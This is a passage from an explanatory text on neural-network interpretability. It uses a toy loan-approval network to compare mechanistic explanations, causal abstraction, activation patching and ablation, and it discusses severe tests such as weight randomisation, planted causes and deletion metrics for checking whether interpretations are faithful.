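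The definition assumes that there is something inside the model for an explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the ur-explanation, an idealised account of the model's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. To argue that researchers can find it, they adapt the philosopher Hilary Putnam's "no miracles" argument, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not approximately true. They first apply the argument to networks, whose success on new data suggests that they have captured real structure. They then apply it to interpretations, arguing that if an interpretation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and the activations respond to interventions as it implies, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for it to be completely wrong. Their example of a success is an explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic,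 the kind used on a clock face. They acknowledge that other published explanations do less well layer by layer, and that replacing part of the network with them noticeably changes its performance.

The part about interventions is essential because an account can match every activation and still be wrong. Suppose the lender's network has a spare first-stage unit that computes $H + P$ but has no effect on the output. The consultant could list both units correctly and claim that the second stage adds income to the spare unit's value. He would be right about every activation and output but wrong about how the network reached its decisions. Taken literally, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition would allow this account. They say elsewhere that an explanation's causal structure must match the model's at each stage, and the definition needs to include that requirement.

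They also describe three criteria, taken from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, for saying that activations represent a property:

- The activations carry information about the property.
- The model uses that information, so removing it makes the model worse at its task.
- The activations can misrepresent the property, so putting in the information from another input can make the model treat this one as having the property when it doesn't.

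The spare unit meets only the first criterion. Much early research on language models tested only for that criterion. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that between 2016 and 2019 researchers extensively catalogued the information present in activations, mostly by training small classifiers to extract it. They caution that researchers still need to think carefully about what the presence of information proves.

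Gauderis and colleagues raise a different problem with the definition. It compares the explanation with the model layer by layer, but designers can often spread the same computation over more or fewer layers, and some circuits run across several. The steps that make sense to a person may therefore not match the layers.

### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as mechanistic if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

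A model-level explanation covers only the neural network. A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a model-level explanation accounts for those probabilities. A chatbot is a larger system that uses the probabilities to pick tokens, and it may also search the web or run the model many times. Reading the system's written reasoning gives a system-level explanation. Model-level explanations are limited because people deal with whole systems. If the lender's website had rejected Ben's form before it reached the network, no account of the network could explain his refusal.

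An explanation is ontic if the things it mentions are real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of someone saying a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. This describes a chain of causes, but there is no aether. Similarly, the consultant's account relies on a stored value $H + P$ that the original two-stage network doesn't contain. It is harder to tell what is real in large networks, because researchers have to posit features they can't observe directly, as physicists did with subatomic particles.

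A causal-mechanistic explanation, the kind the new mechanists ask for, gives every step between cause and effect. A heated metal rod expands because its atoms vibrate more vigorously and move further apart on average. The general law "metals expand when heated" also explains the expansion, but it leaves out these steps, as do correlations and purposes. In Ben's case, "the network refuses anyone with fewer than two true inputs" is a law, and "the lender built it to avoid bad debts" gives a purpose. The mechanistic explanation is that the first stage added 1 and 0 and stored 1, and the second stage added 0, which left the total at 1, below the required 2.

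An explanation is falsifiable if some possible result would count against it. "The network assesses the applicant's overall quality" is not falsifiable, because it is compatible with any stored value. The consultant's account is falsifiable because it specifies exactly what the network stores.

These conditions identify one type of explanation, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that other types also have value. An explanation can meet all four conditions and still be unintelligible, as a complete record of the arithmetic for one mammogram would be. To address this, Ayonrinde and Jaburi separately require good explanations to compress what they describe in a way that helps people understand it.

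### Removing a part or swapping its contents

Ablation tests whether a part of the network contributes to an output. The researcher runs the model normally, then again with the part's activation replaced by zero, an average or a random value, and compares the two outputs.

Carla has a clean history and a listed postcode but no income. Her stored value is 1, the postcode brings the total to 2, and the network approves her loan. If the stored value is set to zero, the total falls to 1 and the network refuses the loan, so the stored value matters. Replacing it with its average over the eight forms changes nothing, because that average is also 1. The result can therefore depend on the choice of replacement, which is one of several ways such experiments can mislead.

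Even the first result doesn't show what the stored value represents. When that value is set to zero, only the postcode is left to add under the true account, and only the income under the consultant's. Neither can reach 2 alone, so the network should refuse everyone under both accounts.

Activation patching is more informative because it replaces the activation with one that means something. It takes four steps:

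1. Run the model on one input, the source, and save the activation of interest.
2. Run the model on another input, the base, and note the output.
3. Run the base again, but overwrite the activation with the saved one.
4. Let the rest of the model compute as usual, and compare the output with the one from step 2 and with what the interpretation predicts.

To test the consultant's account, take Ben's form, $(I,H,P) = (1,0,0)$, as the source and Carla's, $(0,1,1)$, as the base.

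| | True account | Consultant's account |
|---|---|---|
| Value stored for Ben | $I + H = 1$ | $H + P = 0$ |
| Value stored for Carla before the patch | $I + H = 1$ | $H + P = 2$ |
| Added to the patched value in Carla's run | $P = 1$ | $I = 0$ |
| Total after the patch | 2 | 0 |
| Predicted decision | Approve | Refuse |

The network approves the loan, which refutes the consultant's account but gives the true account little support. Ben and Carla have the same stored value, so the patch changes nothing, and the output would be the same even if the stored value had no effect on it. A better test uses $(0,0,1)$ as the source and $(1,1,0)$ as the base, an applicant the network normally approves. The true account predicts that the patched value of 0 will lead to a refusal, while the consultant expects a stored value of 1, a total of 2 and an approval. The network refuses the loan, as the true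 account predicts.

Patching can also hold some variables at their actual values, as part of Halpern's test requires. In the example of the bank that rejected all women, one can run the bank's procedure on a man with bad credit and patch in "did not fail a credit check" from the woman's run.

### When a simple account is an abstraction of a network

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a general condition that covers experiments like these. It compares a network to the weather or an economy, which scientists understand by grouping a huge number of small variables into a few large ones. The theory of causal abstraction defines when such a simplification is accurate. Networks are easier to study than the weather in one respect, because researchers can measure and change every small variable exactly.

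Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network, treated as a causal model, and $\mathcal{H}$ the simpler account. Each variable in $\mathcal{H}$ corresponds to a group of variables in $\mathcal{L}$, and a function converts the group's values into a value of the simpler variable. Together, these functions form a map $\tau$ from complete states of the network to complete states of the account. A second map, $\omega$, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the account. The account is an exact abstraction if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

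$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network after the intervention, and "Solve" gives the values of all the variables when the model runs. The condition requires that intervening on the network, running it and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention first and then running the simple account.

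Suppose a version of the lender's network uses two first-stage units. Unit $u$ is 1 if the applicant has an income or a clean history, and $v$ is 1 if they have both. The conversion function $u + v$ maps this pair to the stored sum in the simple account. Copying Ana's pair, $(1,1)$, into Ben's run gives a total of 2 and an approval. Setting Ben's sum to 2 in the simple account also gives an approval, so the condition holds for this intervention.

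If the simple account has only an input and an output, it meets the condition by matching the model's outputs. Geiger and colleagues treat behavioural tests, including those for LIME's stand-in models, as this simplest case. Behavioural faithfulness is therefore the least demanding form of abstraction, and each intermediate variable in the account adds a claim that experiments can contradict.

Older versions of the theory required the groups of low-level variables not to overlap, which is unrealistic for networks whose features share neurons. Suppose one neuron holds $S + Q$ and another holds $S - Q$, where $S$ is the stored sum and $Q$ is an unrelated quantity. Overwriting either neuron would alter both. But a researcher can recover $S$ as half the sum of the two activations and $Q$ as half their difference, replace $S$ alone, and convert back. Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to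 cover interventions of this kind.

In this framework, activation patching is called an interchange intervention, and an account's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps whose outcome it predicts correctly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls an account with 100 per cent accuracy an exact abstraction, and one with a lower score approximate to that degree. The lender's eight forms allow 64 combinations of source and base. The true account predicts all 64 outcomes correctly, and the consultant's predicts 40, or 62.5 per cent. Guessing would get about half right, so a substantially wrong account can score better than chance. This is a reason for caution about large language models, where researchers aim only for approximate abstraction.

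The framework also needs an account to test. Gauderis and colleagues point out that it assumes researchers already have a high-level explanation and know what kinds of internal parts to compare it with. (There is also a proof that it accepts far too many explanations if the maps between network and account can be arbitrarily complicated.)

### From Dallas to Austin

Nobody wrote down the steps that a large language model follows, so researchers have to find candidate steps before they can test them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) identifies candidate steps in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". It might have learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin, or it might identify the state first and then its capital. Lindsey and colleagues found internal features that represent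 Texas, which is evidence of the intermediate step.

The researchers found these features by training substitute components rather than by inspecting single neurons, which often respond to many unrelated things. The substitutes were trained to reproduce the output of some of the model's layers using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features are usually easier to label than neurons. Replacing the original layers with these substitutes produces a replacement model. For a given prompt, researchers can then draw an attribution graph, which shows how the active features influence one another and the answer.

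The obvious objection is that the graph describes the replacement rather than the original network. A replacement for the lender's network that stored $H + P$ would make the right decision on every form, but a graph traced through it would show the postcode entering at the first stage, which is not where it enters in the lender's network. Gauderis and colleagues object more generally that attribution graphs require only that the replacement as a whole behave approximately like the original, so its components need not correspond to anything in the original. Linking a feature to a particular place in the original model requires a further assumption, for instance about how the layers combine their results.

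Lindsey and colleagues therefore also intervened on the original model. When they swapped the representation of Texas for one of California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a graph alone, because an intervention that only disrupted the model might have produced any wrong answer, but the two-step account predicted "Sacramento". The result would also be hard to explain if the Texas features existed only in the replacement model.

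The swap supports the claim that the original model has a step representing the state and that this step can determine the answer. The rest of the graph needs its own interventions, because each arrow is a separate claim about what influences what. The swap also doesn't rule out a direct association between Dallas and Austin operating alongside the two-step route, which could contribute to the normal answer but be too weak to prevail once the state has changed. To test for this, one could remove the representation of Texas without replacing it and see whether the model still favours Austin.

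### Does explaining one decision require a mechanism?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that understanding a model's behaviour requires knowledge of its internal mechanisms. But they mainly want to explain how networks generalise to new data, and individual loan decisions or diagnoses are secondary. Gauderis and colleagues similarly associate behavioural methods with questions about why a model made a particular decision, and mechanistic methods with questions about how it solves a general class of problems.

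Under this division, Ben doesn't need to know the mechanism, and there is a good case for that. He wants to know what to change, and the same changes would get him a loan whether the network stores $I + H$ or $H + P$. Someone who understands causes in terms of interventions could also regard his poor history and unlisted postcode as a complete answer. Adding the stored value wouldn't change any prediction about his next application.

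But the division doesn't work for every decision. Both banks gave the woman with bad credit the same answer, one because of her gender and the other because of her credit. She is asking about a single decision, and the reason for it depends on the steps between input and output. Gauderis and colleagues themselves point out that saliency maps give the same explanation for two models that compute the same function by different mechanisms. Such an explanation wouldn't show whether a bank had discriminated against the woman.

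A mechanism can also contain causes that are missing from the inputs. No single input is a but-for cause of Ana's approval, but her stored value is, because changing it from 2 to 0 would lead to a refusal. In the Dallas study, which also concerned one answer to one prompt, the explanation "because the prompt mentions Dallas and asks for a capital" correctly identifies what mattered in the prompt, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the model worked out the state first.

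An explanation of one decision must include the model's internal steps if the question is about those steps, or if they determine which inputs caused the decision. Otherwise, an accurate account of the inputs can be enough. When internal steps are needed, the explanation only has to cover the ones the decision depended on, which usually takes far less than a full account of how the model works.

### Building an explanation from explained parts

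A causal abstraction can be correct but uninformative about most of the network. Gauderis and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which every part an interpretation claims to explain must be described well enough to reconstruct what that part does.

*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) represents models as diagrams of boxes joined by wires. The diagram shows the structure, and a separate mapping specifies what each box computes. An interpretation attaches human terms to the diagram, for example by labelling a wire "brightness" and its values 0 and 1 "dark" and "bright". In most neural networks, only the inputs and outputs have such labels. Tull and colleagues would prefer models designed with meaningful parts throughout, because people can then reason from the diagram. For example, if no path of wires leads from the postcode to the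 output, the postcode can't affect the decision, whatever the boxes compute.

Gauderis and colleagues apply these ideas to trained networks. They require the meaning assigned to each part from its place in the structure to agree with a description of what the part is observed to do. A label based on structure alone may not reflect the part's real function, and a description based on behaviour alone may give the same meaning to two parts that work differently inside.

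Agreement isn't sufficient, since "this box computes a mathematical function" is true of every box. Their further requirement is compositional faithfulness. Let $[\![f]\!]$ be what part $f$ computes, $I_S(f)$ its description in human terms, and $I_C^*$ a procedure that reconstructs a computation from a description. The interpretation is compositionally faithful within a tolerance $\epsilon$ if, for every part,

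$$d\big([\![f]\!],\, I_C^*(I_S(f))\big) \leq \epsilon,$$

where $d$ measures the difference between the two computations. "Adds income and history" passes for the lender's first stage, because anyone could rebuild the stage from it. "Processes financial information" fails.

Gauderis and colleagues state that this standard includes both behavioural and explanatory faithfulness, because correctly reconstructed parts must reproduce the whole when combined. That is true if the reconstructions are exact, but even a small error allowed in each part can change the decision. If a reconstructed first stage gave Carla 0.95 instead of 1, her total would be 1.95 and the network would refuse her.

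Many ways of dividing up a network may meet the standard, and Gauderis and colleagues prefer the one with the shortest description. They illustrate this with a classifier that turns 64 input features into four scores, two for animals and two for colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire. Describing the classifier as a single box takes 2,096 bits. Splitting it into an animal part and a colour part that share an intermediate result reduces this to 1,824. Cutting the colour part's link to the shared result reduces it further to 1,744 and separates the two tasks, provided the classifier's outputs stay the same.

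A shorter description helps only if it is also easier to understand. Gauderis and colleagues measure the length of a description separately from the difficulty of interpreting its parts, and count a shorter division as an improvement only if the reduction in length outweighs any added difficulty. They link the two measures by favouring structures that people tend to find interpretable, which works to the extent that people can understand the network's important mechanisms. The proposal is so far a theory with a small worked example. Applying it to a large language model would require efficient ways to measure faithfulness and complexity, as well as separate methods for describing the parts and testing those descriptions.

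## Tests that a false interpretation would fail

The consultant's account of the lender's network is false, but it gives the right decision for all eight forms. A lender who compared it only with past decisions would accept it, so passing that check is weak evidence that an account is true. Patching exposed the mistake because the true account and the consultant's predicted different decisions for the patched network.

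The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that passing a test supports a claim only if the test would very probably have revealed the claim's flaws, had there been any. She calls such a test severe. Suppose half of a method's heat maps are faithful, and every faithful map passes some test. A pass raises the probability that a map is faithful from 50 per cent to only 53 if 90 per cent of the unfaithful maps also pass, but to 95 if only 5 per cent of them do. LIME and SHAP normally give scores without estimating how often such scores are wrong, so their users don't know which of these situations they are in.

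Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, apply a similar standard to rival explanations. They use a measure of how well a hypothesis $H$ explains a piece of evidence $E$, given what people already know:

$$\mathcal{E}(E,H) = \frac{P(H \mid E) - P(H \mid \neg E)}{P(H \mid E) + P(H \mid \neg E)}.$$

Explanatory power ranges from −1 to 1. When two incompatible explanations both fit the old evidence, a new result decides between them if one explains it almost perfectly and the other would have explained its absence almost perfectly. For the heat maps, the rival hypothesis is that the map is unfaithful. The power of this hypothesis to explain a failed test is 0.91 if 5 per cent of unfaithful maps pass, but only 0.36 if 90 per cent do. In the second case, a pass is weak evidence that the map is faithful.

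Boge and Mosig give the example of the botanist Robert Brown, who saw pollen grains jittering on water. A vital force in the pollen could have explained the motion, until Brown saw lifeless particles move in the same way. Boge and Mosig are mainly interested in explanations of the world that a model helps scientists find, and testing those can take new laboratory work. Testing an explanation of the model itself is easier, because anyone with access can run the model again.

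Researchers were slow to run tests that a false interpretation would fail. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) complained in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that work on heat maps and single neurons relied too much on intuition, which had sometimes led to illusory progress.

### Randomising the weights

Julius Adebayo and colleagues devised a simple test that some popular heat maps failed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, made a new map for the same picture and compared it with the original map. They also made maps for networks trained on pictures with shuffled labels. Neither kind of network has learned to recognize the objects in the pictures, so a map that reflects how the original network made its decision should look very different from theirs.

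Maps made from plain gradients changed, but maps made by guided backpropagation hardly did. Guided backpropagation works backwards through the network as gradients do, but discards negative values on the way. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes it as close to an edge detector, an untrained program that marks sharp transitions in a picture. Adebayo and colleagues found that an edge detector's output can look strikingly like a heat map. It can even pick out the parts of a picture that seem relevant to the classification, so looking at the maps would not have revealed the problem.

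Researchers learn more from a failure on this test than from a pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls such checks necessary but not sufficient. A program could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and colour the pixels with its output. The resulting maps would change completely with the weights, so the program would pass even though its maps explain nothing about the network's decisions.

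A failed test can also be misleading. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes an objection that the results depend on the pictures used. If a picture contains a single object, the maps for a trained and a random network may both follow its outline because there is little else to highlight. Guided backpropagation passed when critics combined several objects, or parts of objects, in one picture.

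The result also depends on how researchers measure similarity. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out one common measure because Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that similarity scores can stay deceptively high after randomisation. Some of the picture's structure survives the random layers, whatever the network had learned. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested an image classifier designed to produce its own map. After randomisation, the new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the old ones, where 1 means the same pattern. But the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would produce.

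For example, if one map gives two pixels scores of 10 and 11 and another gives them 11 and 10, the cosine similarity is 0.995, although the maps rank the pixels in opposite order. Any two smooth maps without negative scores tend to have high cosine similarity.

A method can still fail the randomisation test under a different measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that maps from a method called SplitLRP stayed almost identical on two measures after the researchers randomised the last three layers of a classifier. Because the test has known problems, this result is a reason to suspect that the maps are unfaithful, but not proof.

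The reverse test changes the model's internals but leaves its behaviour alone. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, treats any resulting change in the explanation as a fault. If the lender added 1 to every entry on its forms and subtracted 3 from the total, every applicant would get the same decision as before. One common attribution method multiplies each input by its gradient. Ben's scores under that method would change from 1, 0 and 0 to 2, 1 and 1, so they depend partly on how the lender codes its forms.

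### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation even though the system lacks the relevant mechanism.

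The paper demonstrates this with BERT, a language model whose weights the researchers had randomised. They fed it 300 film reviews and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive. Many correlations were statistically significant before the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read information from activations, also did better than chance. Even a random network gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn that some words occur more often in negative reviews.

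Correcting for multiple comparisons removes the spurious correlations, but not effects that are much larger than chance and no larger than in a random network. For those, *The Dead Salmons* recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and attributing only the difference to training. For probes, this eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. Researchers can also randomise just one block of layers, or compare against a copy from partway through training, depending on which rival explanation they want to rule out.

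The paper calls this comparison a low bar. The consultant's account would pass easily, because it fits the lender's network far better than it would fit a random one. The comparison can rule out a random network as the source of a result, but the account of the trained network can still be wrong.

### Deleting the inputs said to matter

If an attribution is right about which inputs mattered, deleting those inputs should change the output more than deleting others. For images, researchers usually blank out pixels from highest score to lowest and plot how fast the model's confidence falls. They can also start from a blurred image and restore the pixels in the same order, which should raise the model's confidence quickly.

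Deleting pixels can make a picture unrealistic, like the forms behind interventional Shapley scores, so the model's confidence may fall whichever pixels are missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to remove this problem by retraining. They deleted the top-ranked pixels from every training and test picture, trained a new network on the result and measured how much accuracy fell. Several popular methods did no better than ranking the pixels at random.

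Retraining makes the altered pictures familiar, but it also replaces the model whose decision needs explaining. The second lender's model used only the repayment history, and in the lender's records the postcode always matched the history. If the lender deletes the histories and trains again, the new model will use the postcode and lose no accuracy. By this test the history didn't matter, although it was the only input the original model used. The test measures how much information about the right answer the data loses when the pixels are removed, not whether the original model used those pixels.

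For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *ERASER*, introduced two scores that need no retraining. Let $m(x)$ be the model's confidence in its original output for a text $x$, and let $r$ be the words that an interpretation selects as the reason. The scores are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r),$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without those words. Comprehensiveness should be high, because the model needed the words, and sufficiency should be close to zero, because the words alone are enough.

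If deleted entries on a loan form are set to 0, the pair "income and history" gets perfect scores for Ana, 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency. Income alone gets the worst possible scores, because the model still approves her without it and refuses her when it is the only entry left. The whole form also gets perfect scores, so these measures are useful only for comparing selections of a similar size. But masking works as badly for Ben's refusal as it did for ReX. Every selection gets 0 on both measures, so his income gets the same result as the true explanation.

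A good score also does not always reflect the model's normal behaviour. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly improved a model's scores by changing how it treated texts with missing words, which it receives only during scoring. Its outputs and explanations for ordinary texts stayed the same.

Researchers have recently been more cautious about good deletion scores. In the *qZACH-ViT* study, two methods did well on deletion tests, but the researchers discounted those results because the methods' maps stayed almost the same after randomisation, as measured by cosine similarity. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) presents a method that searches directly for a mask under which the classifier's output stays the same. Its maps meet the sufficiency requirement by design, so sufficiency can't be an independent test of them. The maps can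 also look like the output of an edge detector, so the researchers randomised all the classifier's weights and made new masks for 100 pictures. The regions selected before and after randomisation overlapped by only about 4 per cent.

### Planting a known cause

A more direct test is to train a model that must rely on a known feature, then check whether the interpretation method identifies that feature. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) did this with real image and text data in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They reassigned the labels so that the original contents no longer predicted them, then added a mark that did. A network that beats chance on such data must be using the mark. Heat maps, attention weights and selected words did not reliably identify it.

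This is a severe test if the researchers know what the model uses. Often they know only what is informative in the data, which may not be what the model uses. Panknin, Boubekki and colleagues (2024) argue that explanation methods are unfit for quality control and need scrutiny themselves, because popular ones systematically give importance to inputs unrelated to the outcome.

A loan form might ask for last year's total pay and, separately, for any one-off bonus included in it. The bonus has no connection with repayment, but a good model would subtract it from the total to get regular pay. An attribution that marks the bonus as important is right about the model, whose output would change if somebody altered the bonus entry, even though it is wrong about what predicts repayment. Many of the supposed errors may be of this kind. They matter to a scientist looking for the causes of a disease,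 but they don't show that the method misidentified the reasons for a decision.

Planted causes also tend to be simpler than natural ones. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) used controlled cases where they knew which passage a language model had relied on. All the methods they tried had difficulty with longer texts and favoured certain positions in the text. A method that does well on short texts with one decisive passage may therefore fail on an ordinary document. Finding a planted cause shows that a method can detect similar causes, and failing to find it is strong evidence against the method.

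### How tests inside the network can mislead

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the circuit alone still does the task. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that seemingly minor choices about the ablation greatly affected the faithfulness scores. To see why, suppose someone claims that the lender's two-stage network decides by postcode alone, and tests this by ablating the stored sum of income and history.

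| Replacement for the stored sum | Share of the eight decisions that stay the same |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50% |
| Its average, which is 1 | 75% |
| Its value for a randomly chosen form | 62.5% on average |

The claim is false throughout, but it looks considerably better with the average because the replacement changes what the rest of the network has to do. When the stored value is set to zero, the postcode would have to supply a total of 2 by itself, which it can't. When it is set to the average of 1, a listed postcode is enough for approval. Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit's score depends on the researchers' choices as well as on the circuit. *The Dead Salmons* cites work from 2025 in which minor experimental choices changed even which circuits researchers found.

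Some patching errors are harder to notice. Because networks spread features over many neurons, researchers often patch a direction, a particular mixture of several activations, and leave other directions unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that such a patch can change the output through a normally dormant pathway.

In one version of the lender's network, a spare unit stores $H + P$ but has no effect on the output. Suppose this version also has a second unit, whose value the network adds to the total but which is 0 for every form. Carla's values for the two units are 2 and 0, and Ben's are 0 and 0. A researcher patches the sum of the two units from Carla's run into Ben's and leaves the difference between Ben's two units unchanged. The sum must become 2 and the difference must stay 0, so both units become 1. Ben's total rises from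 1 to 2, and the network approves his loan.

The spare unit still did nothing. The approval came from the second unit, which plays no part in any real decision. The researcher would naturally but mistakenly conclude that the network stores $H + P$ in this direction and uses it to decide. Patching each unit separately would reveal the mistake, because neither patch changes anything.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also covers some explanations that everyone would accept. That may be a good reason not to reject every result that fits the definition, but researchers still need to check whether the patched activations could have arisen in a normal run.

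Ablation can also miss a part that matters. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed layers from language models and found that later layers partly compensated. Suppose the lender's network had a backup unit that computed $I + H$ only when the main unit was inactive. Ablating the main unit would then change no decisions, and a researcher might infer that it did nothing, although it had produced every one of them. Following Halpern's definition of an actual cause, the researcher can hold the backup at its actual value, inactive, and then remove the main unit. The decisions then change. This works only if the researcher knows about the backup, which is hard to guarantee in a network with billions of weights.

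### What the attention experiments tested

The dispute over attention weights shows that researchers can accept the same experimental results and still disagree about how to interpret them. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that attention weights in text classifiers often correlated poorly with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. Jain and Wallace also kept the rest of the model fixed and searched for very different weights that would give nearly the same output, and they often found some. They argued that if a model would have given the same answer while attending to other words, it is misleading to say that it gave the answer because of the words it attended to.

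Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that a model's attention weights cannot be swapped freely, because the model learned them together with everything else. Training a whole model to produce different weights with the same outputs was harder than finding substitute weights for one text at a time. On some datasets, a model that gave every word equal weight did about as well as the original, so those datasets could not be used to test whether attention explains anything. They also noted that finding a second explanation refutes the first only if a decision can have just one explanation.

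Ana's approval, with its three sufficient sets, supports this last point. Pointing to one of them doesn't show that the others were irrelevant.

Jain and Wallace's experiment severely tested the claim that a particular set of weights was necessary for the output, and the claim often failed. It was a poor test of the weaker claim that the model used the words it attended to, since a model could use those words and still give the same answer when it attended to others. Even the weaker claim needs evidence beyond the weights, because a high weight shows how strongly the model drew on the activation at a word's position, and that activation may already contain information from the surrounding words.

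### Faithfulness to interventions the model has learned to handle

Deletion and the attention experiments share a difficulty. They put the model in states it has never met, and then treat its reaction as a clue to its normal reasons. A definition from August 2026 tries to exclude such cases. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an attribution faithful if it satisfies two conditions for a stated family of interventions. The first is agreement, which means that the scores predict the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out. If $\hat{\Delta}$ is the predicted change in the score of an output and $\Delta$ is the actual change, then

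$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \leq \xi$$

for some tolerance $\xi$. The second is validity, which means that the model's training prepared it for the altered states.

Under this definition, many of the earlier problems are failures of either agreement or validity. A probe can fail on agreement because information may be present in the activations without affecting the output. Gradients can also fail on agreement when they don't predict the effect of removing a word entirely. Blanking out words or pixels fails on validity if the model never trained on blanks. Sparse autoencoders re-express a network's activations as a small number of active features. Madsen and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding that randomised sparse autoencoders did as well as trained ones on some standard tests, including one that edits the features and observes the effect.

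Ana's case shows how much depends on the family of interventions. Suppose we score each of her three inputs by the effect of removing it, as Madsen and colleagues do for words. All three scores are 0, which correctly predicts that removing any one input won't change the decision. Adding the scores for income and history predicts that removing both won't change it either, but the model then refuses her. The attribution is faithful for single removals and unfaithful for pairs, so calling it faithful means little without naming the interventions.

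### Building a model to pass

Madsen and colleagues, who work at a company called Guide Labs and include Adebayo, argue that standard training never prepares a model for such tests. They therefore built the conditions into a language model, Steerling-8B. Its training hid tokens at random and had the model reconstruct them, so a missing word is a familiar state. Near the output, the model represents its current state partly as a set of concepts with human-readable labels, drawn from a library of over 33,000. The score for each possible next token is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder that no concept covers:

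$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y).$$

By the company's own figures, Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. If that holds up, it undermines the common assumption that such constraints must make a model much weaker. The evidence about faithfulness has to be interpreted more carefully.

Removing a concept's contribution changes the output score by exactly $\phi_c(y)$, because the score is a sum. This is true by construction, which is better than passing a test, but it also means that checking it provides no evidence about anything else. The concept module contains 4 per cent of the model's parameters. Most of the rest determine which concepts become active, and the sum doesn't explain how. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

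Training a model with some inputs hidden gets it used to blanks, but can also change which inputs it uses. Suppose the second lender retrains its model with entries hidden at random. Because the postcode always matched the history in its records, the new model will learn to use the postcode whenever the history is missing. Hiding either entry then changes nothing, so both score 0 for every applicant. These scores correctly measure the effect of hiding each entry from the new model, where either can replace the other, but they would be wrong for the original, which used only the history. This approach can help a lender choose its next model, but it can't explain a refusal already made by an existing one.

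An attribution can also be numerically correct with misleading labels. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also contains hidden information about gender. The attribution would correctly predict the effect of suppressing the concept, but a reader would still get a false idea of why the model gave its answer. Their definition of an inherently interpretable model therefore also requires that the variables be part of the computation, that the labels describe them accurately, and that the concepts account for a stated share of the output.

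Accurate labels are the one condition that a model's construction cannot guarantee, so severe tests are most useful for checking them. Even if a lender's network had a concept called "reliable payer" whose effect on every decision was known exactly, an auditor would still have to check the label by changing only the postcode on some forms and seeing whether the concept's value changed.

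## When several interpretations pass the same tests

Severe tests eliminate false interpretations, but more than one interpretation may pass them. Suppose two auditors study the lender's network with the same methods, and each produces an account that passes every test. If the accounts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and the tests haven't shown which.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions determine its parameters uniquely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to explanations, calling an explanation identifiable if no other meets the same standard of validity. Researchers who study circuits don't explicitly assume that explanations are identifiable, but they routinely write about finding "the circuit" for a task, which implies there is only one.

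### Compatible and incompatible accounts

Two accounts are a problem only if they conflict. Ana's approval has three explanations, one for each pair of her inputs, and all three are true. Accounts at different levels of detail can also be true together. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats an interpretation of a circuit as an abstraction of that circuit, so the values inside the circuit determine the values in the interpretation.

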